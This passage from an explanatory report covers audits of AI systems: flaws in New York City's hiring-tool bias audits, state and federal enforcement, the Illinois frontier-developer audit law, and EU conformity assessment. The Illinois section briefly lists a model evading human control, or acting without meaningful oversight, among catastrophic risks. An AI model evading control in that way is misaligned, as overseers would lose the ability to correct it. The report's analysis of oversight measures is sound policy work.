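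In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each group's ratio as if everyone of unknown race or sex belonged to that group. In the worst case, where the tool selected none of these people, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. It is very unlikely that every group fits this worst case, since the same people can't belong to all of them. When the researchers instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow this uncertainty by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the law does not require.

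The law also lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish the exemption, but the ratio for a very small group could be mostly noise. A minimum number of applicants would make more sense than a minimum percentage, because the precision of the estimate depends on the group's size rather than its share of the data. Under the current rule, an auditor may omit a group with 19,000 of a million applications, which is plenty for a precise estimate, but must include a group with 15 of 500.

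Under the law, auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a small group has a selection rate of 60%, and two larger groups have rates of 50% and 42%. The last group's ratio is 0.70 if the auditor compares it with the small group, but 0.84 if the auditor compares it with the other large group. The tool meets the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80 only under the second comparison.

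Tools are also hard to follow over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of the successors seemed to use data from the same period as the first audit. Employers often replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits. In 86%, they couldn't identify the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

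Some companies nevertheless made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor had to set its own.

### Why auditors struggled to do better

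Some of these faults arise because the law places the duty on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the data and controls the tool. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted sharing data and that confidentiality agreements were an obstacle. One described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the records. The city had little choice, because most vendors are based elsewhere and it can regulate only employers within its jurisdiction.

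The rules also leave open how auditors should get access to the tool, what evidence they should collect and how they should interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes. One auditor said the guidance barely covers how to sample data, so someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that give excellent results. The rules prohibit inferring people's race or sex, but interviewees said auditors often did so from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed half its applicants were women because half the population is.

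These accounts come from a small group. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined to take part. Those who took part may have exaggerated their competitors' bad practice, but their complaints about data fit what Gerchick and colleagues found in the reports.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators examine a small random sample of audited systems in depth, running each tool with its developer and auditor to check that the submitted data is genuine. Even a few checks could discourage companies from picking favourable records. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and want the city to keep all the reports on one public website. Registration would remove much of the doubt about missing reports, although employers could still decide that their tools are exempt.

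### Has the law done any good?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), which draws on the same interviews as Groves and colleagues, concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. It also credits the law with giving auditors a standard test and prompting some companies to manage AI more responsibly. One auditor said the audits gave clients a single document describing their system, so staff outside the technical team could join the discussion. Another described the law as a bad but necessary first attempt.

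There is a reasonable case for having passed the law. Researchers know about random test scores and inconsistent ratios only because employers had to publish something, and legislators elsewhere can now avoid the same mistakes. The law also gave specialist audit firms new work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company is one of these firms, criticise the law but call it an important step.

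No study has shown that Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, which weakens the case for leaving the law as it is. *Null Compliance* argues that researchers can't find out whether it did while so many employers' practices remain hidden. One employer stopped using its hiring tools in New York, but that may not have made its hiring fairer, because the people who replaced the tools could be more biased and no law requires an audit of their decisions.

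### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, which seldom reached it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Even with a working helpline, few applicants would have known what to report, because they wouldn't know about a tool that an employer had hidden.

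The Comptroller also rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential cases, involving the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 cases are unproven, and some may involve the same company. The review probably missed some violations, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which excluded any employer that should have published one and did not.

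DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better training and more use of technical experts. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process to find breaches without complaints, or fully investigate the breaches the Comptroller had identified. Its reply is unconvincing because a regulator that waits for complaints and loses most of them would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common.

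The sources disagree about whether DCWP could have done more. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement. The department could read the reports employers had already posted without any special powers.

### Enforcement in late 2026

DCWP has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that a new research and analytics division can support complex investigations. The paper lists algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protection, and advises companies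 to inventory their automated hiring tools.

The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees.

It is unclear whether any employer has paid a penalty under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in June 2025. Timko and Schmidt, summarising the Comptroller's findings, call such actions "rare", which suggests there had been some, but neither they nor DLA Piper mention a fine. Until the city publicly penalises someone, an employer with a poor impact ratio may think it safer to risk a fine than to publish the ratio.

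## How do other American laws and regulators use audits?

Few American laws require employers to get a bias audit, as New York City's does. In California, courts can treat an employer's testing, or the lack of it, as evidence in a discrimination case. Government agencies have also required testing in settlements with companies they accused of harming people. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly outside audits of how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risks, but these audits won't measure bias.

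### Evidence in a California discrimination case

The California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's employment discrimination law, took effect on 1 October 2025. They prohibit employers from using a tool that discriminates, even if it only helps a person decide. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) explains that employers can't avoid liability just because AI made or influenced the decision.

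The rules don't require anyone to test a tool. But when someone brings a claim, evidence of anti-bias testing is relevant, and so is its absence. A court can consider the quality, scope and age of the tests, what they found and what the employer did about it.

If a rejected applicant sued the supermarket, a recent audit of its own cashier applicants that found an impact ratio of 0.93 would help its defence. An audit from 2023 that pooled applicants from twenty other employers would help much less. An audit that found a ratio of 0.70 would probably hurt the supermarket if the supermarket had changed nothing in response, although publishing that ratio would satisfy New York City's law.

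In California, employers therefore take a legal risk if they avoid testing, though commissioning an audit can also create legal risk. The rules set no measure or pass mark and don't specify who should do the testing, so courts will have to decide how much more weight to give an outside audit than the employer's own analysis. Employers must also keep data from their automated systems for four years, so both sides have data to test after a dispute begins.

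California's privacy agency has separate rules, in force since 1 January 2026. A business that uses automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must write a risk assessment that weighs the benefits against the risks to people's privacy. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before the rules took effect. They must later send the agency a summary of their assessments, but they don't have to hire an outsider to check them.

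From 1 January 2027, these businesses must also notify people before using the technology, explain decisions on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out from a hiring tool if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An audit of efficacy and bias would be a sensible way to support such a refusal. But the rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands the score, considers other information and can overrule the tool, these duties do not apply to the supermarket, much as New York City's might not.

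### What remains of Colorado's AI Act

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people. It would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. It did not require an outside audit, but a company that met these duties would have had a legal presumption in its favour, and an audit could have helped prove that it had met them.

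The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then amended it before it took effect. The new version starts on 1 January 2027 and mainly requires companies to give people information about decisions and let them correct their data. A bank customer who is refused a loan, for example, will be able to correct their data. A company can apparently comply without comparing how its tool treats different groups.

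### Testing as part of a settlement

In June 2022 the Justice Department settled a housing discrimination case against Meta, which owns Facebook. The department alleged that Facebook's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw housing advertisements. Meta agreed to pay the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, retire a tool for finding audiences, and build a system to reduce disparities in who saw the advertisements. An independent reviewer would verify the results, and a federal court would oversee the agreement until June 2026.

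In January 2023 the parties agreed on numerical targets and chose the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer. Meta's new system compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who see it, and adjusts delivery if the makeup of the two groups differs by sex or estimated race. By the end of 2023, the difference by sex had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of the advertisements covered, and the difference by estimated race had to be at most 10% for 81% of them. An advertisement for a flat would be well outside the limit if women made up half of the eligible audience but 65% of the people who saw it.

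This arrangement was stricter than New York City's audit because it set a pass mark, gave the reviewer a continuing role and made both enforceable in court. But it covered only the delivery of advertisements, so it would not have stopped a landlord from turning away every black applicant who replied to one.

The Federal Trade Commission alleged that facial recognition software used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in stores in mostly black or Asian areas, and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The commission's December 2023 order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to test any automated biometric system it later used for surveillance, both before deployment and at least once a year, and to stop using the system if it could not control the risks.

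Rite Aid would have run those tests itself. The outside assessments that the order required covered the company's information security. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the testing requirements were never really tried in practice.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts Attorney General, Andrea Campbell. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants. She also alleged that some refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons. Earnest agreed to set up a system for overseeing its models, test them for unfair disparities and report to her office.

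Regulators can tailor such terms to what went wrong. In Earnest's case, that could mean removing the college default rate from the model and measuring how many refusals turn into approvals. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and it usually comes after people have been harmed.

### The federal government turns against disparate impact

The cases against Meta and Earnest both relied at least partly on disparate impact. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Under the order, agencies must give low priority to enforcing this liability, and the Attorney General must consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose it. The EEOC then moved to halt its own disparate-impact investigations, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis.

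The fullest legal argument for the policy is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June opinion that rejected the Uniform Guidelines. The office starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure others to do so. It argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability for a disparity alone will adjust their decisions to balance the numbers across groups. It concludes that Title VII can reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

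The opinion would make cases much harder for applicants to win.

| | Uniform Guidelines | 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| What an employer must show about a tool with an adverse impact | Detailed evidence that the tool is valid for the job | That the tool is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose |
| Who must trace the disparity to a specific practice | The employer | The applicant |
| Who must look for a less harmful alternative | The employer, when it studies the tool's validity | The applicant, who must prove that the alternative works equally well |

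Under the Guidelines, an employer would normally commission a validation study, which checks whether a test measures or predicts what the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items of documentation for one type of study and considers the requirement so burdensome that it is unlawful. The Office also considers selection procedures such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores presumptively related to the job. Its examples do not include AI tools, and a court might hesitate to presume that a score from an online balloon game is a good measure of someone's ability to do accounts.

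On this reading, an impact ratio alone would prove very little, and evidence about causes and alternatives would matter more. Suppose an auditor reruns last year's applications without the deduction for career breaks and finds that the shortlisted candidates are just as good, while the impact ratio for women rises from 0.75 to 0.90. That finding is close to what an applicant would need to show, but the supermarket would own the audit and might claim privilege to withhold it.

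The opinion also raises a problem for companies that act on an audit. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a fire department that discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The court held this unlawful because the department lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The office goes further and argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

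A vendor that removes an input only to raise black applicants' selection rate could face a claim from white applicants. The vendor would be safer if it could show that the input did not predict job performance. An auditor who recommends a remedy should record that evidence as well as the improvement in the ratio of selection rates.

In a footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel criticizes even measuring the disparity. It observes that employers often can't know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they study it, and objects that the Guidelines therefore bring race into the evaluation of nearly every practice. But it accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, so an audit could still be used against an employer that learned of a large disparity and kept the tool without a good reason.

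Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the law protects people of every race and sex and forbids only disparities that the job does not justify. She rejects the claim that it forces employers to favour some groups. As an example, she describes a trucking company that turned down women because of a test. Many of them had already done the job successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job.

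The two sides disagree about what employers do when they find a disparity. The law works as Burrows describes if employers replace a bad test with a better one, but the Office of Legal Counsel's objection has some merit if they quietly adjust the results. *Ricci* shows that this can happen, but one case can't show how common it is. Burrows also argues that disparate-impact law is one of the few legal incentives for checking that AI hiring tools work as advertised. This is persuasive, since a vendor can sell a useless tool for years if its clients never learn how the rejected applicants would have performed.

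### Will companies still buy bias audits?

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a new statute, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. Courts may still find the opinion's reasoning persuasive, and other federal bodies have acted on it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its federal hiring rules. According to the law firm Ogletree, the EEOC planned ten changes of its own, including ending the Guidelines and employers' yearly demographic reports, and it has since approved those two changes.

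Several states have moved the other way. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover automated hiring tools. Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest less than three months after Trump's executive order.

Demand for bias audits will probably fall among companies that bought them mainly to satisfy federal investigators. A supermarket chain with stores in Illinois, New Jersey and California still has good reasons to test its scoring tool, and testing it for other states too would cost little more. Federal policy could also change again under another president. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

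Lawyers may want more audits to be privileged, and clients may ask for more evidence that a tool predicts good work. New York City's audit law does not require that evidence.

### Illinois's yearly audits of frontier developers

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, but Illinois also requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

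The audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The supermarket and its vendor would be far below these thresholds.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each of these developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human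 oversight, or evading human control.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on these frameworks and on related public reports. The developer sets its own risk thresholds. If it promises to delay any model that scores above 40% on a test of biological weapons knowledge, then releases one that scores 39%, the auditor can confirm that it kept its promise, even if 40% is far too high. The developer must explain how it uses national and international standards, which gives the auditor some outside basis for comparison. But Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so developers have a reason to promise little.

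The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. It is unclear whether selling advice to the developer would count as a financial interest. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards".

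Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* that the act describes a profession that does not exist. Many firms can audit controls and others can test models, but they have no settled standards for auditing a frontier developer. Better standards would not solve every problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

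Other states have started with oversight of the auditors. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license them, and California has passed two laws on standards and registration, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

In Illinois, a developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make leaks less likely, but they could make it harder for another auditor to check the work later.

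The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations from the rules
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the people who took part, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. If the two state offices request access, the act gives them only a version with redactions, so they may have to judge a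 developer's compliance without seeing the most sensitive findings. The developer keeps the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including failure to get an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. Members of the public can't sue under the act. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more. A developer can also comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, but only if that law requires comparable outside audits.

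### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed such a law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House of Representatives discussion draft dated June 2026, has a section on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection for frontier AI.

Another proposal is the FRONTIER Act. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls it a meaningful step forward, but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The records matter because they show what a developer considered when it made a decision. Suppose a developer releases a model in March despite a worrying test result. If it writes down its reasons only when the auditor arrives in December, the auditor can't tell whether anyone considered them in March.

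### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed it and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

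In the accord, the companies agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their safeguards work. Their own staff would deal with any problems, supervised by an independent committee of the board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes this but points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise either by hiring a rigorous outsider or by hiring a firm that helped design its safeguards and giving it a narrow scope.

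Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships with developers, independent reviews of their work and reports that state what they left out. She also recommends accreditation where appropriate. Her article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry requirements could bring it work and keep out competitors. Her description of the gap is still convincing, because Illinois addressed part of it by banning financial interests and payments that depend on the result.

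Desai also warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers. Illinois avoids this by requiring audits only of companies with revenue above $500 million, but a smaller company could still train a dangerous model.

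## How do regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom use audits?

The European Union's AI Act requires vendors to check many AI tools against the law before selling them, but lets most of them do the checking themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for an outside audit every year. In the UK, the data protection regulator has used its own staff to audit companies that make recruitment tools.

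### Which AI systems need an outside assessor?

The EU's AI Act does not require an outside audit for most of the systems it classes as high-risk.

The EU AI Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers systems for sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The second covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling either kind, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the act's requirements. Some assessments involve a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

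The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who assesses the AI systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the act, updated the rules for products.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | The vendor |
| Biometric systems that fully follow official standards | The vendor or a notified body, as the vendor prefers |
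| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |

The vendor of the supermarket's scoring tool would therefore assess itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* says the vendor first verifies that its quality management system complies with the act, then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. The vendor also checks that it designed and developed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. The mark on a hiring tool therefore shows only that the vendor has declared the tool compliant.

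The vendor probably couldn't get a notified body's approval even if it wanted to. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the types of system for which organisations can become notified bodies, and the list covers regulated products and biometrics but not hiring tools. The vendor can still hire a private auditor, but the act gives that auditor's opinion no special weight.

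Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the vendor's quality management system and technical documentation, and it keeps the quality system under surveillance afterwards. It can also examine the training data and run its own tests if the vendor's are unsatisfactory. If it can't verify compliance any other way, it can demand access to the trained model.

Adding AI to a regulated product does not automatically mean that a notified body must assess it. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow the relevant standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still assess its own product, but only if it also follows standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

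Self-assessment lets thousands of vendors avoid waiting for a small number of outside assessors. Its weakness, as is usual with first-party audits, is that the vendor loses money if its tool fails the assessment. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough staff.

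A vendor must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a self-learning system don't count as substantial if the vendor planned and documented them in the first assessment. For example, if the vendor documented that the scoring tool would adjust its weights every month within set limits, those adjustments would not require a new assessment, but replacing the tool's language model probably would.

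### What the AI Act requires of a hiring tool

The act's requirements cover the same five properties that auditors examine, but leave most of the measurements open.

| Property | What the vendor must do | What the act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them | Which measure to use and how large a gap is acceptable |
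| Efficacy | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions | What level is appropriate |
| Robustness | Make the tool resilient to errors, faults and attacks | How many tests to run and how many failures to accept |
| Explainability | Make the tool transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output | Which explanation method to use |
| Privacy | Protect the tool against attacks on confidentiality, in addition to following the GDPR | How much leakage is too much |

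The act's rules on bias mainly concern data, so a vendor could train its tool on well-balanced data and still sell a product with an impact ratio of 0.70 at the supermarket's cut-off. The act also requires vendors to manage risks to fundamental rights, which should lead a careful vendor to test the impact ratio, but it sets no minimum. People harmed by a decision may have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

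The Digital Omnibus makes it easier to test for bias. It lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must protect the data, restrict access and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

One of these conditions bars the vendor from sending the sensitive data to other parties or letting them access it, which could be awkward for outside auditors. A lawyer might argue that an auditor working under the vendor's instructions is not another party, but it is safer for the vendor to run the auditor's code itself and hand over only the totals. The auditor would then need another way to check that the vendor had used the right records.

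Public bodies, lenders and certain other deployers must themselves assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. A supermarket using a hiring tool would not normally have to complete this assessment. The Commission is taking comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### New dates and missing standards

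The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Tools already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If the vendor starts selling its scoring tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the supermarket could still be using it in 2032 without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and leave old models in place, although a vendor that keeps rebuilding its product will find the exemption hard to use.

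The act's requirements are so general that vendors need technical standards to interpret them in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that recognised European organisations write these "harmonised standards". Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, vendors that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. To save time, the two organisations decided to skip the final vote on a draft if their members had already supported it during consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The organisations would leave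 consultation comments for the next version, so the first version of a standard could contain faults that experts had already pointed out.

By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers quality management systems, including governance and documentation. The standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Like a management-system certificate, it concerns the vendor's processes rather than its tool's performance.

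Standards closer to what auditors test are still in draft. One on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, is due to be published on 12 January 2027, according to iTeh Standards. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité also lists drafts on transparency, logging, human oversight and managing bias.

The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that the deadlines will apply whether or not the standards are ready. Without the standards, a hiring vendor could still assess itself, but it would have to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means and would lack the legal presumption. A vendor of facial recognition would have to use a notified body.

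These standards may settle how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool, which is partly a political question. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

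### Evaluating general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the models it covers, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.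 Because there are so few qualified evaluators, a developer could rely on the second exception often.

The Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, only the standards bring a presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate these models itself, either to investigate systemic risks or when a developer's information is not enough to judge compliance. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. These experts would work for the Commission, unlike evaluators under the code, who work for the developer.

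So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Uuk reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there were and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments in response. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The investigations could lead the Commission to use its power to evaluate a model for the first time.

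Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about things such as computing use and test results. The request is reasonable because a regulator's power to inspect a model is of little use without people who know how to test it.

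### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU has more experience with audits under the Digital Services Act. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, including those on illegal content, advertising and the systems that recommend posts or products.

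The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to do so for 12 months after it. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Large accounting firms carried out most of the first audits, and platforms began publishing the reports in late 2024.

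The Commission's rules require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants offer. The auditor must also consider three kinds of audit risk. An auditor might, for example, check whether a platform offers users a feed that is not based on profiling them, as the act requires.

- Inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks the rule because of the nature of its service, before considering its safeguards. A platform that redesigns its feeds every week has a high inherent risk.
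- Control risk is the risk that the platform's own checks fail to prevent or catch the breach.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it too.

Accountants often multiply the inherent, control and detection risks. If the inherent risk is 40%, the control risk 25% and the detection risk 10%, there is a 1% chance that a breach occurs and nobody notices. If the platform has no working controls, the control risk is 100%, and the auditor must reduce the detection risk to 2.5% to keep the overall risk at 1%. In practice these numbers are rough judgements, but the formula shows why an auditor should test more when a platform's controls are weak.

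The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor must recommend improvements and a timetable. The platform then has a month to report how it will carry them out, or to justify doing something else. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It can remove confidential details from the public version, but the Commission gets the full text. The state offices that will oversee AI developers in Illinois will not get the full text of audit reports.

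These rules give readers more information than most commissioned audits do, but the auditors' opinions are less clear when the duties they assess are vague. An auditor can open an app and check whether it offers a feed that doesn't use profiling. It is much harder to decide whether a platform has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against harm to public debate, and two competent auditors could disagree.

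The audits have not replaced the Commission's own investigations. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit.

### The UK regulator's audits of recruitment tools

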